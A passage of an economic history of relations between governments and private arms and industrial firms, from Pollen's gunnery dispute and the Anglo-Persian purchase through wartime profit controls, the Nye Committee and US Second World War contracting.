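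Pollen had regained his outside option, the ability to sell to other navies, but only after losing most of his value to the Admiralty, the buyer he knew best. Russia bought some of his equipment, but the outbreak of war ended promising talks with other navies. By then the Admiralty had also struck him off its list of contractors, the penalty that had badly hurt Cammell Laird in 1907.

### Copying, or a sound technical choice?

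Katherine Epstein, a historian at Rutgers University, argued in her book *Analog Superpowers* (2024) that Pollen's invention was stolen. In a 2024 Hoover Institution interview, also titled *Analog Superpowers*, she said that Dreyer exploited inside access to Pollen's and Isherwood's work and produced an inferior copy, partly because he was content to solve an easier problem. The Admiralty never tested the two systems against each other, and Epstein thinks it feared that Dreyer's would lose. She also blamed snobbery towards civilian contractors.

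John Brooks's *Dreadnought Gunnery and the Battle of Jutland* defends the Admiralty, denying that Dreyer plagiarised Pollen and arguing that the Dreyer Tables were better suited to real battle conditions. Naval Gazing credits Pollen's clock with a clear advantage when the range was changing fast or the target kept disappearing from view, but reports that in tests an experienced officer with a Dreyer Table could usually match it. If Epstein is right that no direct trial took place, those tests are weak evidence for either machine.

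The battle of Jutland in 1916 has not settled the argument. Nearly all the British ships had Dreyer Tables. Brooks counted no more than eleven hits by the British battlecruisers in the opening action, against at least 34 by the Germans. Several historians blamed the tables, and one pointed out that HMS *Queen Mary*, which carried an Argo Clock, shot best among the British battlecruisers. That is evidence from only one ship, which the Germans sank during the battle. Brooks blamed poor tactics and training, and thought Pollen's equipment would have made things worse. Sumida's *Gunnery, Procurement, and Strategy in the Dreadnought Era* (2005) rejected Brooks's analysis, but Sumida's own earlier book had drawn heavily on the Pollen family's papers. Epstein argued that British gunnery experts concluded from the war that Pollen had been right about major points, and that the navy copied him again,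 more thoroughly, in the 1920s. She did not claim that his system would have won the battle.

Even if the Admiralty was right to prefer Dreyer's machine in 1913, it could still have owed Pollen money for parts of it. The Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors, which heard claims against the government over inventions used in the war, found that parts of the Dreyer Table resembled Pollen's work and awarded him £30,000. The commission's average award was less than £750, based on the total of about £1,334,000 over 1,794 cases recorded in Hansard (1930). But Pollen's money came more than ten years after the Admiralty had turned him down, and by then his company had practically stopped trading.

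In the United States, the inventors did much worse. Hannibal Ford, a contractor to the US Navy, built a range-keeping machine very similar to Pollen's and asked the navy to indemnify him against patent claims. Epstein found an April 1918 letter in which Franklin Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, dealt with the indemnity. The indemnity removed much of Ford's financial reason to avoid infringing the patents.

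To prove infringement, Pollen and Isherwood had to show what was inside the American machines, which the government said was a military secret. In 1937, Chief Justice Booth of the Court of Claims upheld the refusal. He acknowledged that no decided case covered a witness's right to withhold details of weapons in use, but saw no reason why a rule that applied in war should not apply in peace. An employee of the manufacturer could not describe the device either, because the terms of his job forbade it. Pollen had died that January, but the litigation continued. In *Pollen v. Ford Instrument Co* (Galston 1939), the plaintiffs asked only for drawings of equipment that Ford had sold to buyers other than the American government, and the government intervened in that case too.

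In September 1940 Henry Tizard, a British scientist, was in Washington to exchange military secrets. He wrote in his diary, which Epstein quotes, that an American admiral was reluctant to give Britain full information about Ford's device in case some of it reached the inventors and helped their lawsuit.

Epstein's argument about law is therefore stronger than her argument about machinery. Historians can dispute whether the Dreyer Table was a copy, or even a mistake, but it is much harder to deny that secrecy kept the inventors from getting the evidence they needed in the American courts. The navy that had bought the machines was also the party withholding that evidence.

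### The purchase of Anglo-Persian

By 1914 nearly 250 British warships, built or under construction, used oil for some or all of their fuel. Britain had plenty of coal but little oil. Ships designed to burn only oil could not switch to coal, so the navy depended on its oil suppliers.

Anglo-Persian's concession covered about half a million square miles and had nearly fifty years left to run, but the company needed money for wells, pipes and storage at a time when investors distrusted small oil companies. Its parent, the Burma Oil Company, had advanced it £144,848 to pay the dividends on its preference shares.

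The Admiralty first planned a twenty-year supply contract. In the debate of 17 June 1914, printed in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), Churchill explained how this plan had grown into a purchase. A long naval contract would greatly increase the company's value, and he saw no reason why the state should not share in a gain it had created. The Admiralty had sent a commission to Persia under Admiral Edmond Slade, with two outside experts. The commission reported that the concession, if well managed, would probably safeguard the navy's fuel supply.

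The Spectator (1914) reported that under the agreement of 20 May, the government would pay £2,000,000 for ordinary shares, £1,000 for preference shares and £199,000 for debentures, which are secured loans to the company. *The Purchase of the British Government's Shares in the British Petroleum Company* puts the resulting stake at 51 percent, while the Encyclopaedia Iranica puts it at 53. Counting only ordinary shares, the government held two-thirds in 1919. The £2 million for ordinary shares went into new plant and development, not to the existing shareholders. Most of the debenture money repaid recent loans, including about £86,000 from Burma Oil.

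Unlike the American government at Intel in 2025, the British Treasury would appoint two directors, who could veto any decision of the board. The Auckland Star's *Oil for the Navy* (1914) reported an Admiralty memorandum promising that they would use the veto only in the national interest, a loose limit because the government would decide what that interest required. The veto still fell short of full management, since the directors could use it to stop a sale of the company to Shell but could not by themselves make the board drill a well. The government also declined to require the company to buy British machinery, saying that this would hamper the company's commercial freedom.

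The fuel contract was secret. Churchill would say only that it covered less than half of the navy's needs and that the price would vary with the company's profits. The Encyclopaedia Iranica gives the contract's length as thirty years. Churchill also told the House that the Treasury would recover in profits whatever the Admiralty lost by paying a high price. This was an overstatement, because with two-thirds of the ordinary shares the state could expect to recover at most about £2 of every £3 it overpaid, and the other owners would keep the rest.

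### The arguments in Parliament

Churchill called the supply of oil "a problem of peace and a problem of price". In a war, he said, a government with money and command of the sea could always buy oil, and the navy had reserves for many months. Standard Oil dominated the trade in the Americas, Shell and Royal Dutch dominated it elsewhere, and the Admiralty was paying more than twice what it had paid for oil a few years before. Shell might also absorb Anglo-Persian. If the state owned one substantial supplier, it could bargain better with all the others. Churchill compared the plan to the Royal Dockyards, which competed with private shipbuilders.

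Several MPs doubted that there was a ring of oil companies to break. Samuel Samuel, whom Churchill accused of having "great interests" in the question, named independent companies in Trinidad and Romania. When the resolution returned to the House some weeks later, Lord Charles Beresford said, according to Hansard, that the Admiralty already bought from nine companies that were unconnected as far as he knew. Shell had offered to let the government publish the prices it had quoted. Arthur Markham asked whether the Admiralty had received an offer of three years' oil at 35 shillings a ton. Churchill refused to disclose even past prices, so MPs could not test his main argument. He had himself conceded that rising demand explained much of the increase in price.

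John Gretton objected that the government was staking £2.2 million on a single proven field, which he described as one well, when it could first have spent £50,000 or £100,000 on test drilling. George Lloyd was more worried about the consequences, and asked whether Britain meant to defend the oilfields with force and whether ministers had consulted the government of India and the War Office before they signed. Churchill had answered part of this in June, when he said that local tribesmen and Persian police would guard the pipeline, and that if Persian oil were lost, the navy would only have to keep paying the higher prices it already paid. *Persian Oilfields*, a newspaper report of the time held by Papers Past, reported that the House had approved the purchase in principle on 17 June by 254 votes to 18.

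It is unclear how often, if ever, the government's directors used their veto afterwards. In July 1916 the Chancellor of the Exchequer said their role was to "watch the interests" of the government (Hansard, 1916). They may not have needed to do more, because a board that expects a veto has good reason to drop a proposal before a vote. The government did protect its share of the company by agreeing to take two-thirds of the 3,000,000 new ordinary shares that Anglo-Persian issued in 1919. By March 1920 its holding had a nominal value of £5.2 million (Hansard, 1920).

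### Why the two firms fared so differently

Pollen lost most of his advantage when the navy inspected his Argo system, because officers who studied it could take its ideas away with them. Anglo-Persian lost nothing by letting Admiral Slade's commission examine the oil seepages in southern Persia, because the company still owned the concession, and a favourable report made it more valuable. The Admiralty also had Dreyer's machine as an alternative to Pollen's, whereas Churchill told MPs that no other oilfield then available could meet the navy's needs on the terms he wanted.

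Anglo-Persian's owners got a better deal than Pollen, but they had to give up most of the ordinary shares and accept two directors who could overrule the whole board. In return, they received capital that the stock market was unlikely to provide and a customer that would buy oil for decades. Pollen kept his company and his freedom to sell abroad, but he had hardly any potential buyers left. His eventual award was less than 1.5 percent of what the government had agreed to invest in Anglo-Persian.

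## State control of industry in the First World War, and the inquiries that followed, 1914–1939

When Britain entered the First World War in August 1914, its armaments industry had spent five years working mainly for the navy. The War Office ordered shells from Armstrong, Vickers and the other firms it already knew. It had reason to be cautious, since a badly made shell can burst inside the gun. But these firms promised more than they could deliver and lost skilled men to the army. By the end of May 1915 contractors had supplied only about a third of the shell bodies due.

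In May 1915 *The Times* blamed a shortage of shells for the failure of a British attack at Aubers Ridge in France. The report helped bring down the Liberal government. The coalition that replaced it created a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George, and in July Parliament passed the Munitions of War Act. The old arms firms remained important suppliers, but Lloyd George could now direct thousands of other companies, limit their profits and build state-owned factories.

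### Controlled establishments

The Act's main instrument was the "controlled establishment", a works that stayed in private hands but came under special rules. The clause printed in Hansard (1915) let the minister apply these rules to any establishment doing munitions work if he thought it expedient for the war. The owner then had to pay profits above a limit to the Exchequer and submit any proposed change in wages to the minister. Arming All Sides' *A Businessman's Organization*, part of a history project critical of the arms trade, reports that there were more than 5,000 controlled establishments by 1916 and that the ministry also ruled on discipline, timekeeping and output.

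The Act banned strikes and lockouts in munitions work and sent disputes to compulsory arbitration. A worker who left a munitions job without a certificate of the employer's consent could not take another for six weeks. Trade unions had accepted some of these limits in talks at the Treasury in March 1915. The engineers' union wanted a cap on employers' profits in return, so the cap was part of a bargain with labour as well as a way to save money.

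These powers worked better against individuals than against large groups. In July 1915 about 200,000 South Wales miners struck in defiance of the Act, and the government conceded most of their demands within a week. It abolished the leaving certificates in 1917 after further strikes.

The profit rule compared each firm with its own past:

standard profit = average net profit of the two corresponding periods before the war

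profit the owner could keep = standard profit × 6/5

payment to the Exchequer = net profit − profit the owner could keep

A firm that earned less than its limit paid nothing, but the state did not make up the difference. John Simon, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that a company making 5 percent before the war could now make 6 percent, not 25.

In the debate recorded in Hansard (1915), the MP Charles M'Curdy described an engineering firm that had never made war material until it volunteered to make fuzes. Before the war it had capital of £146,000, a turnover of £142,000 and a profit of £18,550. It had since raised its capital to £468,000 and its turnover to £1,800,000. Under the formula it could keep £22,260, which was less than 5 percent of its new capital, compared with nearly 13 percent before the war.

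M'Curdy did not give the firm's wartime profit. If it had kept its old profit margin, it would have made about £235,000. The division of that sum depended heavily on how the law defined a normal profit:

| Rule | Firm keeps | State takes |
|---|---|---|
| The bill's formula, using the firm's pre-war profit | £22,260 | £212,900 |
| Philip Snowden's amendment, which removed the extra fifth | £18,550 | £216,600 |
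| The bill's formula, with the standard raised in line with capital | £71,400 | £163,800 |
| M'Curdy's amendment, which based the standard on profit as a share of turnover | £235,100 | £0 |
| A 50 percent tax on profit above the pre-war figure | £126,800 | £108,300 |

Both amendments failed, but the minister could replace a standard he considered unfair. In December 1915 Christopher Addison, Lloyd George's deputy, told the Commons that the rules made allowances for new plant and took account of lost future trade, according to Hansard (1915). A firm like M'Curdy's would probably have kept more than the £22,260 in the first row.

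The arrangement in the last row resembles the excess profits duty Parliament imposed later in 1915 on businesses outside the ministry's control. Arming All Sides' *Restricting profits?* points out that these businesses could at first keep half their extra profit, while a controlled firm lost everything above its limit. A controlled firm at its limit therefore had little reason to hold down its costs. Under the Finance Act of 1916, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, the tax authorities could count munitions levy payments towards the duty, so that firms did not pay twice on the same profits. In 1917 Parliament raised the duty to 80 percent and ended the separate munitions levy.

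Either system needed honest accounts. Lloyd George told MPs that the ministry could not simply accept firms' figures, and he planned a board with at least two accountants to check them. One MP replied that the Inland Revenue already had years of accounts for every firm. But its files were private, so the new board would have to collect the same information again.

### National factories and the men who ran the ministry

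By the end of the war the ministry had more than 200 national factories. Local manufacturers formed boards to run many of the shell factories. Established arms companies managed most of the factories that made heavier shells, an early British version of the government-owned, contractor-operated plant. At Gretna, on the Scottish border, the ministry built a vast works of its own to make cordite, the explosive that drives a shell out of the gun.

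The new factories also gave the ministry a way to check private prices, which the pre-war Admiralty had lacked when buying armour. Lloyd George told the Commons in 1919 that the ministry's costing system and its own factories had cut the price of an 18-pounder shell from 22s 6d to 12s, and that of a Lewis machine gun from £165 to £35. Longer production runs would have lowered costs anyway, so the factories cannot account for the whole fall.

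Britain made about half a million shells in 1914 and more than 76 million in 1917. Faster production caused some of the defects that the War Office had feared, and many of the shells the army fired on the Somme in 1916 failed to explode.

Businessmen ran much of the ministry. Lloyd George wanted men of "push and go", and recruited Eric Geddes from the North Eastern Railway and Percy Girouard from Armstrong. William Weir, a Glasgow engineering manufacturer, directed munitions work in Scotland before taking charge of aircraft supply. Many recruits continued to draw salaries from their firms. The state now had compulsory powers over industry, but it depended on industrialists to tell it what a factory could make and what the work should cost.

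The ministry closed in 1921, after selling most of its factories. It had controlled much of British engineering for about four years without changing who owned the firms.

### American telephones and radio

The United States government took over the country's telephone and telegraph lines in August 1918, sixteen months after entering the war. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had long wanted public ownership of both. The Bell System, which consisted of American Telephone and Telegraph, its local companies and its manufacturer, did not resist for long. Its managers kept running the network, and in October the company signed a contract with Burleson that protected its investors.

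The government agreed to cover interest and the existing dividends, and to set aside 5.72 percent of the plant's value each year for depreciation. The local companies kept paying the parent 4.5 percent of their revenue for its services. Burleson introduced a charge for new connections and raised long-distance rates. When states objected, the Supreme Court ruled in June 1919 that his wartime powers overrode theirs. The higher charges still fell short of the guarantees, and the Treasury covered a deficit of roughly $13 million.

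The telephone lines went back to their owners at the end of July 1919. Burleson had the legal power to run them without the company's agreement, but only the company's staff were available to him who could do it. The company got secure dividends for a year and rate increases that state regulators might have refused, and the public blamed Burleson for the increases. Permanent control of the telephones would later come through regulation rather than government ownership.

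The Navy had taken over the country's commercial radio stations in April 1917. It also protected manufacturers against patent claims, as it had for Hannibal Ford's gunnery machine, so they could combine inventions whose owners had been suing one another. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels tried to keep radio under government control after the war, but Congress refused.

Daniels then faced having to return the stations to American Marconi, which was largely British-owned and British-managed. General Electric was also negotiating to sell British Marconi the Alexanderson alternator, which generated radio waves directly and was the best long-distance transmitter then available. According to an official naval history reproduced on the website United States Early Radio History, Marconi wanted exclusive use of the alternator and offered $3,048,000 for 24 of them, or $127,000 each. General Electric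 preferred to charge royalties, and Marconi then offered another $1 million towards development costs.

In April 1919 Captain Stanford Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard met General Electric's executives in New York. According to a participant's account in Radio Broadcast, the company's Owen Young questioned Bullard at length and became convinced that the sale would be unpatriotic. The Navy was asking General Electric to give up its only large customer for the transmitters, but Bullard had no order forbidding the sale and the Navy had no money to buy them itself.

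Young responded by creating a new customer. The government pressed American Marconi to sell, and it had leverage because the Navy still held the company's stations. General Electric bought the business and put it into a new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). The Naval Submarine League dates RCA's incorporation to 17 October 1919, while Hagley's *RCA 100 years!* (2019) gives 17 November. On 20 November, RCA absorbed American Marconi's assets and agreed to share patents with General Electric.

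The company's rules limited foreign shareholders to a fifth of the votes and reserved its directorships for Americans. A government representative could also attend board meetings. The Navy had secured an American-owned radio network without paying for one, and General Electric had become the major shareholder in the country's leading radio company. American Marconi had proposed a joint monopoly to General Electric in June 1915, according to a timeline from The College of New Jersey. The Navy objected mainly to foreign control rather than to monopoly. The Justice Department did object to monopoly, and in 1932 a consent decree forced General Electric to give up its stake.

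### Old Hickory

DuPont, the explosives maker, was in a stronger position in 1917 than General Electric would be two years later. Its wartime growth had begun with European orders. In October 1914 France agreed to pay more than twice what the American government usually paid for DuPont's powder, half of it in advance, according to Financial History (2017). Such orders raised American capacity for smokeless powder, the propellant for guns, from about 50,000 pounds a day to 1,250,000, of which DuPont owned around 90 percent.

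The army estimated that it would need 500 million pounds in 1918, and the allocation it expected would leave it 332 million short. Major-General William Crozier (1920), in *Ordnance and the World War*, described his efforts as Chief of Ordnance to close the gap by hiring DuPont to build and run a plant at public expense. Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, approved the company's first proposal verbally in October 1917, then withdrew his approval by telegram. He thought the payment excessive. The terms changed several times over the next five months:

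| | October 1917 proposal | November 1917 proposal | January 1918 contract | March 1918 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily capacity (pounds) | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| Payment for construction | 15% of spending, to cover overheads and profit | 8% for overheads and 6.5% as a fee, which DuPont would later repay | $500,000 for plans, plus 3% of spending up to $1.5 million | $1 |
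| Fee per pound of powder | 5 cents | 3.5 cents | 3.5 cents | 3.5 cents |
| Bonus | Half of any saving below 44.5 cents a pound | Half of any saving below 46 cents | Half of any saving below 44.5 cents, adjusted for materials | Same as January |

Under the last two agreements the government paid DuPont's overheads separately. The October percentage would have come to nearly $11.8 million, but nobody knew how much of that was profit, because part of it would have paid for the company's engineers, buyers and head-office staff.

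The dispute came to a head in December. The government had made its own offer, under which DuPont would recover all its expenses and receive $1 million toward its profit, with arbitrators to settle the rest. *Report on War Department Bills S. 1716-S. 1722 Relating to Industrial Mobilization* (1936), by the Senate Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry, described the offer as liberal. Pierre du Pont, one of the company's ten largest shareholders, advised the board to refuse it. He objected to "allowing our own patriotism to interfere with our duties as trustees" for the stockholders.

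The committee, usually called the Nye Committee after its chairman, Senator Gerald Nye, blamed this refusal for a three-month delay. According to Crozier, DuPont offered on 10 December to build the full plant at once and let three arbitrators decide its pay, an offer the committee's summary leaves out. Baker rejected the offer two days later. The War Industries Board, whose advice he had been following, then told him that DuPont had met all its objections and that he should not lose another day. Crozier wanted to vindicate himself, since he lost charge of the Ordnance Department that month, but he gave precise dates and the terms of each offer. On his evidence, DuPont's demands caused much of the early delay and Baker's refusal caused the rest.

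Baker tried to do without DuPont. On 15 December 1917 he put Daniel Jackling, a mining executive with no experience of making powder, in charge of building government plants. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *January 17, 1918* mentions political objections to giving one company such a large contract. The Nye Committee wrote that DuPont refused to help, but Crozier said that Jackling received plans from the company, including blueprints covering 35 acres of paper. Within six weeks Jackling had decided that he needed DuPont as well. On 29 January 1918 the government signed a contract with DuPont for the Old Hickory plant near Nashville, Tennessee, while Jackling kept building another at Nitro, West Virginia.

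| At the armistice | Old Hickory | Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | DuPont | Jackling's organisation |
| Ground broken | 8 March 1918 | 1 February 1918 |
| Planned daily output (pounds) | 900,000 | 625,000 |
| Share complete | 93% | 83% |
| Powder made (pounds) | 25.6 million | 4.5 million |
| Total spending | $95.2 million | $58.5 million |

The state had built its own alternative supplier, and the results showed how much DuPont's experience mattered. The plant DuPont ran at Old Hickory started five weeks later and produced more than five times as much powder before the war ended.

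In the compromise, Baker accepted the contractor he had tried to avoid, and DuPont gave up its percentage on construction for a one-dollar fee, an arrangement it would use again in the Manhattan Project. Crozier thought the company wanted more freedom to spend, especially on staff incentives, which was awkward while its own fee rose with every dollar spent. DuPont made $1,961,560 from running the plant, or about six cents a pound. The Nye Committee estimated that another year of war would have raised this profit to about $15 million a year.

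Crozier calculated that the October plan would have produced 110 million pounds of powder by the armistice for $142 million, instead of the 30 million pounds that the two plants made for $154 million. This assumes that DuPont would have kept to its schedule. He also admitted that no shortage had occurred and that the United States had about 200 million pounds of powder when the fighting stopped. The delay was dangerous because nobody knew when the war would end, but as it turned out, faster construction would mostly have produced a larger surplus.

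DuPont profited from that surplus, so the contract was worth more to the company than its one-dollar fee. The army stored more than 20 million pounds of powder under water at Old Hickory, which ruined it for military use. DuPont bought over 16 million pounds of scrap powder at an average of 4.2 cents a pound to make lacquer and other products. It had sold most of that powder to the government for more than 47 cents a pound. One of its subsidiaries also bought the village at Old Hickory for $650,000. The village and a short railway had together cost the government $21 million.

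### Krupp's royalties

Vickers had a 1902 licence to make shell fuzes designed by the German firm Krupp, and owed Krupp a royalty on each one. Arming All Sides' *Vickers and Krupp*, which draws on government files, found that Vickers added 1s 2d to the price of each fuze it sold to the British government to cover the royalty. Wartime law forbade payments to Germany, so Vickers was supposed to pay the royalties to an official who held enemy property. It stopped paying him but kept charging the government for the royalties.

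Officials did not deal with the problem until 1916, when a new law suspended the Krupp contracts. By the end of the war the government had paid £300,329 in royalties. It deducted the overpayment from Vickers's final settlement. It had also promised to protect Vickers against up to £320,000 in later claims by Krupp.

Krupp brought a claim before an Anglo-German tribunal for more than £300,000, plus interest, for the period to September 1917. Government lawyers feared a bill of £500,000 if Krupp won. In 1926 Vickers settled directly with Krupp for £40,000. Vickers was also buying the British rights to other Krupp patents at the time, so Krupp may have gained more than the £40,000.

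The case was embarrassing because British guns had fired shells with Krupp's fuzes at German soldiers, and both companies expected to profit from each shell. It does not show that either company prolonged the war or supplied the enemy during it. Vickers had bought the rights twelve years before the fighting began, and the British army had gained a good fuze. The government's mistake was to keep paying the royalty for two years without checking where the money went.

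### The Nye Committee and the "strike by industry"

By the early 1930s many people in Britain and the United States believed that arms makers helped to cause wars. *Planning and Profits* (Miller, 2015) traces the popular phrase "merchants of death" to a 1934 book by H. C. Engelbrecht and Frank Hanighen, though the idea was much older. That year the US Senate set up the Nye Committee, partly to consider whether the government should make all its own arms.

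The committee's best evidence concerned prices. In its *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), it listed profits of 21.8 to 36.9 percent on six cruisers that private yards had built since 1927. The Navy had never examined the builders' costs. Navy officials had told Congress that the profit on the cruiser *Chester* was $983,000, but the builder told the committee it was $2,946,706. By the committee's figures, government yards built cruisers for about $2 million less than private yards did. That gap was large, though such comparisons depend on which overheads each side counts, as the War Office had found with Woolwich and Elswick.

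The evidence that companies promoted conflict was weaker, though not negligible. Three American shipbuilders had nearly $54 million of naval work at stake when the great powers met at Geneva in 1927 to discuss limiting their fleets. They secretly employed a lobbyist, William Shearer, who campaigned against an agreement and later claimed credit for new cruisers. The conference failed, but Britain and the United States had serious disagreements over cruisers, so Shearer's boasts are weak evidence that he changed the outcome.

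The committee's more original argument was that companies could strike against the state. Such a strike is harder to see than a union's, because a company can reject one price after another while officials grow desperate. The committee said that some of these disputes had stayed hidden for sixteen years. Old Hickory was its main example, and copper was another. In August 1917 the War Industries Board offered copper producers 22.5 cents a pound, and they refused. The Federal Trade Commission then found an average cost of 13.6 cents, but producers held out for 25 cents and got 23.5.

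Seizure was not much of a threat. Courts had awarded the owners of seized goods such generous compensation that a company might do as well from seizure as from a sale. The government also lacked people to run seized plants. Bernard Baruch, who led the War Industries Board, could not recall the government taking over a single important industrial company. When officials talked of seizing the copper industry, its spokesman told them there were too many small mines to seize.

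Baruch defended private profit on practical grounds, writing to the committee in 1935 that the industrial system ran on investment and profit, and that nobody should test whether it could run on anything else "when the enemy is at the gates." Elbert Gary of United States Steel had said during the war that manufacturers needed reasonable profits to do their duty. The committee answered that wartime contractors took almost no risk, since the government advanced them money, covered their costs and paid them if it cancelled an order. This is a strong reply to demands for very high profits, but it does not explain how the state could have found enough managers to replace the contractors.

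A legal dispute with Bethlehem, a steelmaker and shipbuilder, made the committee more pessimistic. The government had sued to recover what it called fraudulent profits on wartime ships. A court-appointed referee found that Bethlehem had made a profit of about 22 percent on its costs but had not committed fraud, because officials had understood the terms when they signed and could not have compelled an unwilling organisation to do the work. He supported this conclusion by citing the large peacetime profits that the committee itself had exposed, so high prices in peace were used to defend high prices in war.

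All seven senators wanted strict regulation, but they disagreed about ownership. Four wanted the government to own enough plants to meet its peacetime needs for warships, guns, powder and other munitions, while the other three preferred to control private companies. Congress did not adopt the majority's plan, but it passed the Neutrality Act of 1935, which required arms exporters to obtain licences and restricted sales to countries at war. According to SNAC, a directory of archival records, the hearings led DuPont to avoid military work until shortly before the Second World War.

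### The Royal Commission and French nationalisation

In Britain's unofficial Peace Ballot of 1934–35, more than ten million people voted against the private sale of arms for profit. The government appointed a Royal Commission in February 1935 under John Eldon Bankes, a retired judge. Lloyd George and Addison argued before it for state manufacture, drawing on their experience at the Ministry of Munitions. They said national factories had supplied good weapons cheaply and had given the state cost figures it could use to challenge private prices. Other critics said that no company should have a financial interest in international tension, and that private lobbying and foreign sales undermined disarmament.

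Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, led the case for private manufacture. He argued that Britain needed far more arms in war than in peace, so a state monopoly would either keep large factories idle or be too small when war came. Private firms could use their skilled workers on civilian and export orders in peacetime. Armstrong had survived this way after losing its government contract in 1862. Hankey also warned that changing the system would disrupt rearmament.

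The commission reported in October 1936 and unanimously rejected nationalisation. It accepted that a state monopoly might be legally possible but doubted that it would be practical or desirable. Arms production had no clear boundary, because a modern weapon used steel, engines, chemicals and instruments from companies that mostly served civilians. The state would still need those companies in a war. If every arms-producing country nationalised its industry, countries without arms factories would have to buy from foreign governments or build their own, which might spread arms production instead of reducing it.

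The commissioners called for a government body with power over arms production, limits on profits, stricter export licences and plans to take control of industry in wartime. The government accepted parts of this but refused to create the new body. The critics had won much of the argument for closer supervision but had not secured public ownership.

France nationalised part of its arms industry under a law of August 1936, passed under Léon Blum's left-wing Popular Front government, which allowed ministers to take over factories that made war material. The army ministry acquired selected plants, including artillery workshops from Schneider and a tank factory from Renault. In aviation, the state bought controlling shares and combined many of the aircraft makers into six regional companies. Former owners often stayed on as managers, and most engine makers remained private.

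By one common count, French aircraft output fell from about 890 in 1936 to about 740 in 1937, then rose to nearly 1,400 in 1938 and more than 3,000 in 1939. Opponents blamed nationalisation for the decline and for France's weakness in the air when Germany attacked in 1940. The reorganisation did disrupt work, but the industry was already weak, with many small workshops, few modern machine tools and designs that changed too often for long production runs. The government had also placed few large orders until 1938. Once it placed them and paid for new machinery, the nationalised companies expanded quickly. The figures suggest that a change of ownership could slow production for a year or more, and that orders and equipment mattered more after that.

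### Insiders and outsiders in British rearmament

Britain kept its private arms industry after the war, although the industry had little work. Naval orders collapsed, and Armstrong came close to ruin before merging its arms business with Vickers's in 1927. The government still needed to know which companies could expand in an emergency. Miller studied the committees that planned for such an emergency, chiefly the Supply Board and the Principal Supply Officers Committee, and concluded that Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 made their work urgent.

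The committees had little money and turned to a small group of businessmen for advice. William Weir, by then Lord Weir, led the group, which included the Clyde shipbuilder James Lithgow. Weir had worked in the wartime ministry. The businessmen saw secret information about industrial mobilisation and later influenced policy directly. Miller judged their advice honest and thoughtful, but found that they used what they learned to build a business empire at a fraction of the normal cost. The state had no other way to get such good advice cheaply, and part of what the advisers gained in return was knowledge of where public money was likely to go.

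The warship builders outside this circle instead formed a price-fixing ring, the Warshipbuilders' Committee, whose members had codenames and agreed their tenders in advance. They set it up to protect themselves when orders were scarce in the 1920s. When rearmament brought the orders back, it grew into what Miller called one of the most sophisticated profiteering groups of its day.

Miller pointed out that the two popular theories about arms makers are hard to reconcile, since one portrays companies as too close to their own government and the other as playing governments off against one another. Neither describes British shipbuilders in the 1930s very well. The best-connected men gained from inside knowledge, while the companies in the price ring lacked influence over policy. Miller also thought the planning committees had been broadly effective, and blamed the Cabinet for ignoring their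 advice to clear production bottlenecks early, a failure that made British warships slower to build and more expensive. The Admiralty shut down the ring in 1941.

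## Compulsory orders, profit limits and plant seizures in the United States, 1940–1952

The Nye Committee had warned that companies could strike against the government by refusing one price after another. In the summer of 1940, officials feared this was happening again. France had fallen and Congress was voting billions of dollars for arms, but many manufacturers hesitated to sign contracts. They remembered being called merchants of death and expected new arms factories to stand idle after the emergency. In August, Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote in his diary that a capitalist country preparing for war had to let business make money out of it.

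The government took over much of the financial risk. Over the next few years it also acquired powers to reclaim profits, allocate materials and seize plants.

### Paying firms to convert

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, set up the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940. The new corporation paid for factories and machinery, kept ownership and leased them to private companies, which often had the first chance to buy them after the war. By 1945 it had spent roughly $7 billion on some 2,300 projects, including Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan. The government, which also financed plants directly through the army and navy, paid for about two-thirds of wartime industrial expansion. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, cite an estimate that public investment raised the economy's productive capacity by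 as much as half.

Companies that preferred to own their plants could get a fast tax write-off. A law of October 1940 let them deduct the cost of an approved defence plant over five years, when a factory might normally take twenty. For a $10 million plant, the annual deduction was $2 million instead of $500,000. At a tax rate of 80 percent, possible under the wartime excess profits tax, the larger deduction saved a further $1.2 million a year. Officials approved about $7 billion of private investment for this treatment.

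After Pearl Harbor, Congress let government agencies sign contracts without advertising for bids. The law banned paying contractors a percentage of their costs because this rewarded them for spending more. DuPont had requested such terms for construction in October 1917. Agencies could still sign cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, with the fee generally limited to 7 percent of the estimated cost. By the usual estimates, these contracts covered about a third of military purchasing by value. They suited new weapons because, as Bokel and Clark explain in *Acquisition in World War II*, officials could not specify every part in advance and designs often changed during production. The fixed fee removed the direct reward for waste but gave companies little reason to save money, so government auditors had to watch company spending closely.

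The government also found a cheaper way to deal with the copper industry, which had held out for a higher price in 1917. It gave each producer a quota and paid a premium of 17 cents a pound only on output above the quota. In 1943 this cost almost $25 million. Losman and colleagues report that a higher price for all copper would have cost more than five times as much.

Executives on loan from industry filled many senior posts in the war agencies. The best known were the "dollar-a-year men", who took a token government salary while their companies kept paying them. By January 1942 about 250 of them worked at the Office of Production Management, along with several hundred other unpaid staff. Donald Nelson of the retailer Sears, Roebuck led the War Production Board, which replaced the office that month. As in Lloyd George's Ministry of Munitions, these officials often came from firms with an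 interest in the agencies' decisions.

The historian Mark Wilson argued in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that business and government were "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". Duncan (2017), reviewing the book, thought the evidence was more mixed. Companies complained about paperwork, cancelled orders and changing designs, but they also depended on public investment, and large firms dominated the main contracts.

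### Taking back profits

In February 1942 the Supreme Court ruled for Bethlehem in the government's suit over the company's profits on First World War ships. Justice Hugo Black wrote that if the country needed better protection against war profiteering, Congress had to provide it. Ten weeks later Congress passed the Renegotiation Act.

Many members of Congress wanted a fixed limit on profits. According to Time's *The Army & Navy Way*, procurement officers feared this would slow production and disliked it almost as much as businessmen did. They preferred boards that could examine a company's results and adjust its prices. A fixed percentage would have treated efficient and wasteful producers alike, and a limit based on costs would have allowed the wasteful ones larger profits.

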